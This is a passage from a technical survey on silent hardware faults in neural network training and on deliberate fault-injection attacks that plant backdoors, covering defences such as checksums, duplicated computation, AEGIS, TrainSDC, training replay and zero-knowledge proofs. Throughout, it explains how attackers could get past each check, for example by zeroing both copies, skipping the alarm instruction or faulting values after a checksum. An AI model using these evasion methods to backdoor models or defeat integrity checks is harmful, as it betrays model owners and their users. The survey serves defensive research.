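Spikes do the most damage near the end of training, when little time is left to recover. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks. Several faulty machines caused spikes partway through, and later training repaired the damage. But on one machine, a spike near the end left a model that answered no test question correctly. Random guessing would score well above zero on multiple-choice questions, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form.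 The same machine also produced a model with zero accuracy on a second task.

The number format affects whether a fault ruins a run or quietly degrades it. Tyagi and colleagues compared two 16-bit formats, FP16 and bfloat16, with the 8-bit FP8. These are the results for the smaller GPT-2, where a normal result means a final perplexity (a measure of prediction error) within 1% of a fault-free run's:

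| Format | Normal result | Changed result | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because its completed runs varied least in quality. FP8 also crashed most often, so the ranking makes sense only if a degraded model is worse than a lost run. That may well be true when the concern is hidden corruption, since an operator will notice a crash.

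### A normal loss and a different model

Ma and colleagues also trained a model the size of Llama 3 8B for 2,500 steps on each faulty machine without correcting any errors. The loss curves looked identical to those from healthy machines, but the weights gradually drifted away from those trained on healthy machines. The error in the gradient at any single step never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size on any machine, and it stayed below 2% on 12 of the 15.

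The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, although some made errors millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault only starts the drift and that training amplifies it. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of the harm a fault did. A harmless difference in rounding would presumably start a similar drift.

Of the 90 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of machine and task, 28 gave exactly the same test answers as the healthy machine's model, 60 gave some different answers but had similar overall accuracy, and two had zero accuracy. The differences were largest on MathQA, a set of maths problems where the healthy machine's model got only 37% right. On this task, 11 machines produced models that disagreed with the healthy machine's model on 32% to 42% of questions.

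Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 57% of the MathQA answers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults caused no more disagreement than a new shuffle. This holds for five of the tasks if the two failed models are excluded. On ScienceQA, however, six machines exceeded the 14.6% disagreement from reshuffling, and one reached 21.5%. The comparison uses only one reshuffled run per task, which is too few to establish how much disagreement is normal.

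*LLM-PRISM* reports that in some runs, small errors in the backward pass kept pushing the weights away from their fault-free values while the loss looked normal. Tyagi and colleagues tested versions of the larger GPT-2 model on two language benchmarks. Models from these runs scored below the fault-free ones even though their loss had looked normal. Models whose loss had spiked and recovered also scored lower.

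The location of a fault in the forward pass affects how visible it is. Xia and colleagues found that faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that attention uses to decide which words to combine, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Faults in most other forward computations caused bigger spikes that faded.

### An alarm for harmful updates

Altenbernd and colleagues propose an alarm based on how far the optimiser moves the weights. At each step, the program calculates the typical size of the update in each group of weights (the root mean square) and records the largest, R. It raises an alarm if the change in R since the previous step exceeds

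μ / (α√ΔG),

where μ is the average change in R during the early warm-up phase, α is a sensitivity setting and ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step. With α at 0.05, a rise of 4 puts the threshold at 10μ, while a rise of 100 lowers it to 2μ. An infinite or undefined gradient norm always raises the alarm. The program then repeats the step.

The table shows the loss after 10,000 steps, with faults starting about once every 100 steps and lasting up to five:

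| Parameters | No faults | Faults | Faults with the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The alarm slowed training by about 1%. Without it, each fault set training back 30 to 40 steps. But the test favoured the alarm, because the researchers chose faults that cause large errors and switched them off while the program repeated a step. A permanently defective chip might make the same error again during the repeat.

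A ReLU attack would probably not trigger this alarm. Forcing activations to zero doesn't create huge numbers, and the error p − t at the output is never larger than 1 for any class, so the gradients should stay close to their normal size. The alarm also misses even very large updates when the gradient norm stays the same or falls, because ΔG is then zero and the threshold becomes infinite.

### What accidents can and cannot show about attacks

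Accidental faults normally affect whatever data the defective circuit is processing, so they are spread across all classes. Like the zeros from dropout, they do not train the network to associate an error with a particular label. None of these studies tested its models for backdoors, but there is little reason to expect any.

There could be exceptions. Tyagi and colleagues explain that some defects cause errors only when the data exercises a particular part of the circuit. If one class of images did this more often than others, the faults would be linked to that class by accident. The link would probably be weak, and an attacker would still have to discover it.

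The accidents show that the number of wrong values is a poor guide to the harm they cause. On the worst machine in the study by Ma and colleagues, an error rate of 2.9% meant hundreds of thousands of wrong values in a single attention layer's output, yet the pre-training loss looked normal. DeepVenom planted backdoors with only 11 to 49 bit flips because the attacker chose each one for its effect, so evidence that training tolerates random errors doesn't show that it can tolerate chosen ones.

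The size of the run also limits an attacker who can reach only one machine. If 1,000 machines share the examples equally, that attacker can fault at most 0.1% of the target class, whereas FooBaR faulted half of it. The smallest share that worked in the simulation by Cai, Zhang and Yao was about 1.6%, so the attacker would need to reach 16 machines. That simulation used a different kind of fault and much smaller networks, so the figure is only a rough guide.

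### Could ordinary faults hide deliberate ones?

Operators of large training runs expect some hardware to fail, and they remove the machines that do. Google excludes faulty chips within minutes, and Poolside isolated its bad machine and continued the run. Neither company describes checking whether someone had caused the errors. If an attacker's faults all came from one machine, operators might therefore blame a broken chip, though this is an inference, since no published case settles it.

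Accidental faults could hide an attack that needs few faults, because an operator could mistake a few dozen bit flips for an occasional defect. FooBaR needs about 73,000 faults per epoch for a single small network. An operator could only mistake that many for a chip that fails constantly, and one who noticed would soon replace the chip, so the attacker would have to start again on another machine.

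Moving the training run to new hardware could expose an attack, because a real defect stays with the old chip but deliberate faults may follow the run. Testing the old chip is less conclusive. If it works perfectly, someone may have interfered with it, but it may also have a real defect, like the machine that made hardly any errors when it was less busy.

The strongest sign of an attack would be a link between the faults and one class. With ten equally common classes, the chance that ten randomly faulted examples would all belong to the same class is one in a billion. To find such a link, the operator would have to identify the affected examples and not just the step and device where each fault occurred, because a device usually processes many examples in each step.

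## Catching faults while training runs

Engineers designed most run-time checks for accidental faults, which occur at random and are easiest to notice when they make a value very large. An attacker can instead choose a fault that produces ordinary-looking values. For example, FooBaR and DeepBaR force ReLU outputs to zero, and DeepVenom multiplies stored weights by at most 16. A check helps against these attacks only if it detects the zeroed outputs or the multiplied weights.

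### Checksums for matrix products

A checksum tests a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a layer multiplies A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), by B, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 4). The product C has rows (4, 9) and (5, −1).

The program also adds up each column of A, which gives (4, 1), and multiplies this row by B. The result, (9, 8), must equal the column sums of C. Likewise, it adds up each row of B, which gives 3 and 5, and multiplies A by this column. The results, 13 and 4, must equal the row sums of C.

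| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Row 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Expected column sum | 9 | 8 | |

If a fault changes the 9 to a 2, the first row adds up to 6 instead of 13 and the second column to 1 instead of 8. The wrong entry is where that row and column cross. Both sums are 7 too low, so the program can repair the entry by adding 7. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the checksums need only about 0.05% as many multiplications as the product.

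*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) explains that rounding makes the two calculations disagree slightly even on healthy hardware, so the program has to tolerate small differences. Between 256 and 512, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, and a tolerance wide enough for such coarse rounding can hide real errors.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which ByteDance uses in its own training runs. AEGIS computes checksums by adding up the 32-bit results inside the chip before the chip rounds them to 16 bits. It detected nearly all injected errors that were about as large as the usual 32-bit rounding differences. Errors had to be about 10,000 times as large for checksums of the rounded results to detect them. Most training programs multiply matrices with closed vendor libraries, and *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*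 (2026) proposes a way to locate several errors at once without changing those libraries.

In principle, an attacker could make errors cancel. For example, adding 1 to the 4 and the −1 in C and subtracting 1 from the 9 and the 5 leaves every row and column sum unchanged. But four matching faults would be very hard to arrange, and injecting the fault after the check is simpler.

### Why a zeroed ReLU passes

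After the multiplication, a correct ReLU turns C into the rows (4, 9) and (5, 0). A ReLU-skip fault on the 9 makes the first row (4, 0). The checksums don't detect this fault because they cover only C, which was correct.

The program can't use the same sums to check the ReLU's output. Replacing −1 with 0 raises the second row's sum from 4 to 5 and the second column's from 8 to 9, so the sums wouldn't match even without a fault. Altenbernd and colleagues note that checksums don't extend readily to non-linear operations.

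The next layer's checksum doesn't catch the fault either, because the program computes both the checksum and the product from the false zero. *ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in a chain of multiplications, where a checksum computed from a corrupted value matches the corrupted result.

A range check compares each activation with the largest one recorded in that layer on clean data and rejects anything above it. The table assumes a largest value of 12.

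| Correct activation | Fault | Result | Between 0 and 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | ReLU forced to zero | 0 | yes |
| 9 | first exponent bit flipped | 2.6 × 10⁻³⁸ | yes |
| 0.09375 | sixth exponent bit flipped | 1.5 | yes |
| 0.09375 | first exponent bit flipped | 3.2 × 10³⁷ | no |

ReLU often outputs zero, so a range check can't reject zeros. The check catches an exponent flip only if the flip makes the number large enough, and the flip that Cai, Zhang and Yao chose for their attack on feature maps would often pass.

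Limits on gradients have a similar weakness. Altenbernd and colleagues object that normal gradients vary too much in language model training to justify a fixed limit, and silenced ReLUs don't produce unusually large gradients. A limit on weights roughly tripled the number of bit flips DeepVenom needed but did not stop it.

### Running the computation twice

Duplication covers the ReLU as well as the multiplication. The program runs each operation twice on the same inputs, compares the results and repeats the step if they differ. If it runs each operation three times, it can use the majority result and continue without repeating the step.

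*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead of duplication in two ways. Large training runs often recompute activations to save memory, so many operations already run twice and the program only has to compare the results. It can repeat the other operations while a GPU waits for data from other GPUs. In tests with three large language models, the overhead was 3% to 14%, and throughput was 12% to 35% higher than with simple duplication.

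The reported overhead of simple duplication is 100%, but these two ranges imply that it slowed training by less than 60%. The GPUs probably spent part of each step waiting, and duplication doesn't double that time.

The comparison works only if the two copies don't fail in the same way. That is a reasonable assumption for random bit flips, but a ReLU-skip fault always gives zero, so an attacker who hits both copies produces matching zeros that pass the comparison. This attack requires twice as many faults and a very high success rate.

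Suppose the attacker targets 25 ReLUs that should all be positive. The copies match only if each ReLU's fault succeeds on both copies or fails on both. They would match about three times in ten million at the 34.3% success rate of electromagnetic pulses in the LATCH experiment's easiest case. They would match 95% of the time at the 99.9% success rate that voltage glitches reached. But FooBaR faults about 2,900 examples per epoch, so even at the higher rate the attacker would cause roughly 140 mismatches per epoch.

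A majority vote can make a fault worse. If an attacker forces two of three copies to zero, the program accepts the zero and overwrites the correct value. An operator who uses voting should therefore investigate every disagreement, including those the vote seems to have resolved.

Duplicating a computation doesn't protect against DeepVenom, because both executions read the same flipped weight and give the same result unless the flip happens between them.

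### Checking which instructions ran

A program can detect skipped instructions with less computation by checking its control flow, the path it takes through its code. The skipped jump in DeepLaser made the chip run both the copying and the clearing instructions. Suppose the copying code adds 1 to a counter and the clearing code adds 2. A correct ReLU leaves the counter at 1 or 2, while the skipped jump leaves it at 3. Counting the passes through a loop would also expose a convolution that ended early.

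This defence fails if a fault clears the output register directly, because the processor still runs the right instructions. It also does little for GPU code that computes ReLU with a single maximum instruction, because that code has no branch to check. Nobody seems to have measured the overhead of such checks during neural network training.

### Protecting stored weights

ECC is the standard protection for weights in memory. On an NVIDIA A6000, Lin and colleagues found that it takes up 6.5% of the memory, reduces memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. They measured programs that run trained networks, so the overhead during training may differ. According to *GPUBreach* (2026), users who don't share their card may leave ECC off to avoid this overhead.

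ECC doesn't catch a zeroed ReLU output, because the memory computes the check bits from whatever value the processor writes, so a false zero gets valid check bits. GPUThor showed that Rowhammer can sometimes get past ECC, and accidental faults can too. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in a GPU's high-bandwidth memory, which ECC should have corrected but didn't report.

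Data-parallel training allows another check on the weights. Each machine processes different examples, but all apply the same averaged gradient, so their copies of the weights should stay identical. Poolside periodically computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each copy and compares them. If a weight is flipped on one machine, that machine's hash no longer matches the others. The comparison also revealed software bugs, including one that left a single machine with 64-bit optimiser settings while the others used 32-bit ones.

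Comparing copies this way does not reveal a wrong gradient. If silenced ReLUs make one of four machines compute a gradient of 0 for some weight when all four should compute 1, the average is 0.75 instead of 1. Every machine applies that average, so all the hashes match and the comparison misses FooBaR and DeepBaR.

It can also miss flipped weights. To save memory, large runs often divide the 32-bit weights among the machines, which leaves only one copy of each. A flip in that copy reaches every machine with the next update. DeepVenom's victims trained on a single computer, so there was no other copy to compare with.

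Weights should change only when the optimiser updates them, so a single machine could hash them after each update and check the hash just before the next one. This would expose a Rowhammer flip in the weights between updates, but the machine would have to read all the weights again. No one seems to have tested this check against a training attack.

Errors in the messages between machines can also make the machines' weights drift apart. *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* presents PAFT, a method that periodically re-synchronises the weights. But if the other machines copied from one with a flipped weight, re-synchronising would spread the flip. Lei and colleagues observed no silent communication errors in 35 million GPU-hours, which they attribute to the error checks built into network links.

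### TrainSDC

Operators also watch the loss and the gradient norm, which adds almost no overhead but misses most faults. Only three of the 18 incidents that AEGIS found had caused a visible failure, such as an undefined loss.

In *TrainSDC* (August 2026), Xia and colleagues first worked out which faults fade and then designed separate protection for each part of the computation. They trained two small language models (124 and 135 million parameters). They flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values in 1% of the steps, always in the same part of one layer. They recorded the largest rise in the loss and how much of it remained at the end.

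| Location of the faults | Largest rise in loss | Rise remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | small | largest |
| Outputs of normalisation steps | large | large |
| Values, attention output and feed-forward layers | large | mostly fades |
| Gradients in the backward pass | similar for most parts | similar for most parts |

Faults in queries and keys are hard to see because the softmax inside attention and the addition that follows shrink the error. But the model still attends to the wrong words and learns from the result. The pattern in the forward pass was similar when a tenth as many steps were faulty, when the faults were in a different layer, and when they affected 1% of each layer's values.

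TrainSDC protects training in three ways:

- It computes all queries and keys twice and compares 128-bit fingerprints of the results.
- In a few layers, it measures how much each block changes the overall size of the signal passing through. It raises an alarm if one GPU differs too much from the others.
- It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update.

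The scaling works because of how computers store small numbers. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, has the exponent bits 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit to 1 makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. Scaling changes these bits to 01111010, so the same flip turns a 1 into a 0 and makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which does much less harm.

After an alarm, the program discards the gradients and repeats the step. Xia and colleagues turned off fault injection during the repeat, as Altenbernd and colleagues had done.

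The TrainSDC tests used Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, both trained from random weights. The tests injected 813 faults over 814 steps, and each fault corrupted either 10 values (sparse) or 100,000 (dense). The table shows the slowdown and the increase in perplexity over a fault-free run, with Llama first and Qwen second.

| Protection | Slowdown | Sparse faults | Dense faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.04, 5.43 | training broke down |
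| Alarm on loss spikes | about 0 | 4.03, 5.24 | 27.6, 36.3 |
| ATTNChecker | 7.65%, 36.7% | 4.07, 5.06 | 25.4, 37.1 |
| LLMFT, a trained fault detector | 13.5%, 5.62% | 3.86, 5.33 | 22.2, 29.5 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' alarm | 12.1%, 11.2% | 2.49, 3.24 | 1.25, 1.14 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65%, 6.76% | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.17, 0.18 |

The reported losses imply a fault-free perplexity of about 230, which is high because the models were still early in training. An increase of 4 is therefore less than 2%, and TrainSDC's advantage matters most under dense faults. Altenbernd and colleagues' alarm added only about 1% overhead in their own tests. Its relative overhead is probably higher here, because it does its calculations once per step and each step processes less text.

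With sparse faults, the gradient scaling alone removed 98% of the lasting rise in Llama's loss and 95% of the rise in Qwen's. With dense faults, training still produced infinite values when the scaling was used alone.

The alarms missed many faults in the forward pass. They caught 43% of sparse faults on Llama and 41% on Qwen, and 86% and 78% of dense ones, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps. The missed faults apparently did little harm, since training ended almost normally. But those faults were random, and the alarms could also miss a deliberate backdoor attack that doesn't disturb the loss.

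### How TrainSDC would handle an attack

TrainSDC's duplicated calculation reads the same weights both times, so it would miss a DeepVenom flip. The scaling protects gradients, which neither DeepVenom nor the ReLU attacks corrupt directly. An attacker who targeted gradients could get around the scaling by flipping a different bit. In the example above, flipping the sixth exponent bit makes the gradient 16 times as large with or without the scaling.

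The signal-size alarm might catch some ReLU attacks. Suppose a feed-forward layer normally makes the signal 10% larger. If a fault zeroes all the layer's activations, the layer adds nothing, and the faulty GPU's signal differs from the others by about 10%. TrainSDC's tolerance was between 0.7% and 3.3% in most of the layers it monitored, so a 10% difference would raise an alarm. But if the GPU processes 64 examples together and the attacker faults only one, the difference shrinks to about 0.14%, which is below that range.

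The alarm also covered only four of Llama's 16 layers and four of Qwen's 28. It relies on connections that carry the signal around each block, which plain networks such as VGG-19 don't have.

### Attention and recomputed activations

ATTNChecker uses checksums to detect and repair errors in attention's matrix multiplications. Liang and colleagues injected infinite, undefined and extremely large values into four language models, and ATTNChecker corrected all of them. It made training take 7% longer on average. An attacker can avoid this protection by keeping the corrupted values within the normal range or by faulting another part of the network.

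AEGIS uses a simpler property of attention. Each row of attention weights adds up to one, so the gradients for the values must have the same total as the incoming gradients. With attention weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) and incoming gradients of 1 and 3, the gradients for the values are 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.3 and 0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.7, which add up to 4, the same as 1 + 3. If a fault changes the 0.3 to zero, they add up to only 3.7. The test can't detect a wrong query that the program stored before the attention calculation began, because the softmax still makes each row add up to one.

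The most useful part of AEGIS against a ReLU attack is its comparison of activations. Like SpareTrain, AEGIS uses the recomputation that training already performs. It fingerprints the results in the forward pass and again when the program recomputes them. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents. It covers activation functions inside the recomputed parts, so a ReLU zeroed in only one of the two passes would normally cause a mismatch.

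The fingerprint combines all the values with XOR, which cancels two equal numbers, so it doesn't change if a fault zeroes two equal activations. TrainSDC avoids this by adding a second fingerprint that also depends on each value's position.

Lei and colleagues tested AEGIS on eight machines that had produced silent errors. AEGIS identified all eight, while the vendor's diagnostics, which take hours, identified two. The comparison favours AEGIS because the machines had passed strict offline stress tests before joining the cluster.

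### Costs and coverage

| Protection | Measured slowdown | Zeroed ReLU | Flipped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU ECC | 3% to 10%, plus 6.5% of memory | no | yes, if only one bit in a block flips |
| SpareTrain | 3% to 14% | yes, unless both copies fail alike | only between the two executions |
| ATTNChecker | 7% | no | no |
| AEGIS | 0.86% in production, about 2.4% with every check on | in recomputed parts | only between the two passes |
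| TrainSDC | 1.65% to 6.76% | sometimes, in monitored layers | no |
| Comparing copies of the weights | not reported | no | yes, if each machine has its own copy |

AEGIS is cheaper in production because it applies its checksums to only a sample of operations.

### Attacks on the checks

A checksum protects a value only after the program has computed the checksum. If a fault has already changed a weight, the program calculates the expected sums from the wrong weight, so they match the wrong product. Checking too early can also miss faults. AEGIS adds up 32-bit results before the chip rounds and stores them, so its checksum wouldn't cover a fault during the rounding.

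An attacker could also fault the check itself. Most checks end with an instruction that raises an alarm if two numbers differ, and a fault that skips this instruction prevents the alarm. Skipping it once might hide the faults in an entire layer, which would be easier than faulting every ReLU twice, but the FooBaR attacker would still need about 2,900 more successful faults per epoch.

Sending the fingerprints to another machine for comparison would make this harder. That machine could treat a missing fingerprint as an alarm, so the attacker would have to produce a false fingerprint that matched.

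### Cheap tests for ReLU faults

Three inexpensive tests could target ReLU faults directly, though no one seems to have tried any of them against a ReLU attack.

The simplest test compares each ReLU output with its pre-activation, z, before the program discards z. The output should be max(0, z), which is never smaller than z, so if z is 9, an output of 0 is too small. The test works even if the attacker zeroes two copies of the output, because both are too small. It fails if the fault also zeroes z, but a checksum would reveal that if the fault came before the program added up the product's entries.

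The program could also recompute the activations for a random sample of examples. If it checked one example in 1,000, it would have a 95% chance of checking at least one of FooBaR's faulted examples in the first epoch. For DeepBaR, which needs only about 1,170 faulted images, the chance would be 69%, or almost 100% if the program checked one in 100. It should choose the sample after the forward pass, so the attacker can't avoid the sampled examples.

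AEGIS and SpareTrain already recompute activations, but their tests covered accidental or random faults. The debugging tool TTrace compares values inside a training program with those from a trusted reference program. This comparison could reveal a ReLU bug that recomputing with the original code would repeat.

A third test would count how often each neuron outputs zero for each class. If a neuron normally outputs zero on half of all images, FooBaR would raise that rate to 75% for the target digit. With nearly 6,000 images of that digit, chance alone would shift the rate by only a percentage point or two. But rates also differ naturally between classes, since a neuron that responds to loops outputs zero on most 1s. The program would therefore need each class's normal rates for comparison, which it could get from the recomputed sample.

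An entirely silent layer is easier to spot because it is rare in normal training. In DeepBaR's experiments, the layer would have gone silent on at least 90% of the target class's images.

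## Checking a training run and its model afterwards

An owner who ran no checks during training can still look for damage later by repeating parts of the run or testing the finished model. The owner can repeat parts of the run only if they saved enough records. Testing the model needs no records, but the owner has to guess what kind of backdoor to look for.

### Replaying part of the run

To replay a training step, the owner needs the weights and optimiser state from just before it, the same batch, the random seeds and the same software settings. The owner repeats the step on a different machine and compares the resulting weights with those saved after the original step.

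Saving the full state after every step takes too much storage, so owners save it at intervals. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters for 80,957 steps and published a checkpoint every 100 steps. Checkpoints at that interval take up about 13 TB if they include the optimiser state.

A replay can detect a fault only if it includes the step where the fault occurred. If Rowhammer flips a weight at step 550, the checkpoint from step 600 already contains the flipped weight, so a replay of steps 600 to 700 from that checkpoint matches the original run exactly.

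Suppose k of the n steps contain a fault and the owner replays m steps chosen at random. The chance of replaying at least one faulty step is

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If k is much smaller than n, this is close to 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ. The table assumes that a replay always exposes a faulty step. The FooBaR and DeepBaR figures are for batches of 64.

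| Attack | Faulty steps | 1% replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FooBaR, ten epochs | about 9,000 of 9,380 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| DeepBaR, one epoch | about 1,140 of 20,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| One faulty step in each of ten epochs | 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| DeepVenom, 19 flips in separate steps | 19 | 17% | 86% | almost 100% |
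| DeepVenom, all flips within three steps | 3 | 3% | 27% | 88% |

Replaying just two random steps would expose FooBaR 99.8% of the time. A few weight flips are much harder to find. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of three faulty steps, the owner would have to replay 63% of the run, which does not take much less compute than replaying all of it.

Replaying even 1% of the training steps can take a lot of compute. Each step of OPEN-1B took about 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so replaying 810 of them would take roughly 300 GPU-hours.

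### Why honest machines disagree

Two healthy GPUs of different types usually give slightly different results, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, for example, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the format can't represent 257. Adding 1 a second time still gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that GPUs split long sums among their processing units in a way that depends on the chip. Donaghy and colleagues give other causes of nondeterminism, such as random number generators that produce different numbers from the same seed.

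These small differences grow during training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 twice, with the same starting weights and data order. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained networks, the two sets of weights were 0.001 apart after a single step and 0.955 apart after the whole run. An owner who repeats the run on ordinary software and compares only the final weights therefore learns almost nothing.

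### Accepting small differences

Jia and colleagues propose proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves checkpoints and a record of the data behind each update. A verifier replays the segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch and accepts any result within a set tolerance.

The tolerance could let a ReLU attack go undetected. Jia and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on the average size of a few updates. In a batch of 64, a fault affecting one to three images changes only a small part of the averaged gradient, so the faulty weights would probably fall within that tolerance.

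Choosing the largest updates works better for weight flips. In DeepVenom's attack on VGG16, Adam usually moved each of the 138 million weights by at most about 0.00002 per step. A normal update therefore had a length of at most about 0.23, while a flip from 0.06 to 0.96 changes a single weight by 0.9. But over 100 steps, normal updates could add up to a length of 23, and the flip would no longer stand out.

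Comparing the checkpoints weight by weight avoids this problem and needs no replay. In 100 steps, Adam would normally move a weight by at most about 0.002, so a change of 0.9 could not come from Adam. Even a flip that doubled a weight of 0.01 would change it by five times that limit. Nobody seems to have tried this check against DeepVenom, whose attacker could respond by flipping bits in smaller weights.

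Most published attacks on proof-of-learning involve a dishonest trainer who forges the record, which is a different threat from fault injection. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that an earlier attack worked only with loose settings, such as checkpoints 100 steps apart and a 10% tolerance. They then developed attacks that needed less compute and worked under a range of settings. They blame the lack of a good model of normal noise and the verifier's rule of checking only the largest updates, which lets a cheater influence which steps are checked.

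A cheater can also find another batch with nearly the same gradient and claim to have trained on that data instead. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that the errors from such forgeries were often orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences between honest runs. They recommend a tolerance no larger than the differences a verifier measures between honest runs.

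A fault attacker normally can't edit the owner's records, so forgery is less of a concern, but a tight tolerance and the choice of what to compare still matter. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking calculations across different devices, puts the typical difference in one operation's output at between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. A ReLU output of 0 instead of 2 is wrong by at least 200,000 times as much. The fault would therefore be obvious if activations were compared during the replay, but it is much smaller in the weights because its effect is averaged over the batch.

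### Replays that match exactly

Several newer methods remove the differences between healthy machines, so that the verifier needs no tolerance.

Srivastava and colleagues compute each layer in 64-bit numbers and round the result to 32 bits. This normally removes the differences between the trainer's and the auditor's results, but two nearly equal results can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 to 3. The trainer therefore logs the rounding direction for results near a boundary, and the auditor copies it where necessary. An attacker couldn't use the log to hide a forced zero, because copying a rounding direction changes only a number's last digits.

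The method gave identical weights on three types of GPU. It increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and auditing time by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. These factors probably leave out the extra time needed to use 64-bit numbers, since one step of VGG-11 on 16 images took about six seconds. At 96 MB per step, the logs for 100 epochs of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 would take up about 7.5 TB.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead makes every machine add numbers in the same order. The client gives the same job to at least two providers. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where they diverged, then finds the first operation that differs within that step and recomputes only that operation. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, which here means its hardware had no faults. If a fault had forced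 a ReLU to zero on one provider's machine, this procedure would identify the exact operation.

OPEN-1B uses the same library of fixed-order operations. Anyone can replay its training steps on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs or ordinary processors and get the same bits. Training was about 5.2 times slower than with optimised PyTorch, or 6.7 times slower including the hash the team computed at every step.

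An exact replay can't reveal a bug in code that both machines run. While developing the model, Donaghy and colleagues noticed that the gradient norm kept rising, which led them to discover that their attention code was returning zero gradients for the queries.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the computation needed for checking by replaying only a random 1% of updates. The training system records compact summaries of the weights and optimiser state before and after each update, and a signed log lets others verify the checks later. The program chooses which updates to replay only after recording their results, so a cheater can't run just those updates correctly.

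In tests that did not include hardware faults, the method almost always detected tampering with data and weights. If each replay exposes the fault, the chance of missing k faulty updates is 0.99ᵏ. The chance of detection therefore reaches 95% at about 300 faulty updates, a number FooBaR would exceed within one epoch. DeepVenom's 19 flips would go undetected at least 83% of the time if they landed while updates were running. A flip between two updates should be easier to catch, because changing a single weight always changes its summary unless rounding hides the change.

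### Proofs without a replay

A trainer could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs of a single property of the training or its result.

A proof of every training step could expose a ReLU attack. *zkDL* (2023) includes a proof that each ReLU and its backward pass were computed exactly right. If the pre-activation is 2 and the output is 0, the proof's equations don't hold and the trainer can't produce a valid proof.

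The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs is the computation they require. Arun and colleagues estimate that general proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself. Liu and Sharma say zkDL takes less than a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. Srivastava and colleagues cite another system that needed 22 minutes for one step on a network of that size.

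Proofs about the finished model take much less computation than proofs about the training run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a model scores on text that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations it covered took 131 seconds, however long the training had been. But a backdoored model with normal accuracy would also pass this test.

| Method | What it checks | Largest model tried | Reported cost |
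|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | largest updates, within a tolerance | ResNet-50 | storage for checkpoints, and the replay |
| Srivastava and colleagues | exact weights | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus the audit |
| Arun and colleagues | exact agreement between providers | Llama, 1 billion | about 1.6 times the computation for each of at least two providers |
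| Donaghy and colleagues | exact results of any step | 1.61 billion | 5.2 times the training time, 6.7 with hashing |
| Liu and Sharma | a random 1% of updates | 2.02 billion | up to 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory |
| *zkLLMPoT* | the finished model's score | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the covered operations |

### Searching the finished model for a trigger

An owner without records can examine only the model. Neural Cleanse, one of the detectors in the LATCH tests, is a standard way to search a model for a trigger. For each class, it uses gradient descent to find a pattern and a mask, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The loss is lower when the model assigns the patterned images to that class and when the mask is small.

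The search then compares mask sizes across classes. Suppose the median mask covers 60 pixels, masks typically differ from the median by 8 pixels, and one class's mask covers only 15. Neural Cleanse divides the distance from the median by 1.4826 times the typical difference, which gives 45 / 11.9 = 3.8. It flags values above 2 as suspicious, so this class probably has a backdoor.

Flips in feature maps produce the kind of trigger this search looks for, since the simulated attack used a square covering about 1% of the image. DeepVenom's patch also works on any image, but the patch covers nearly a tenth of the image, so its mask might not be unusually small.

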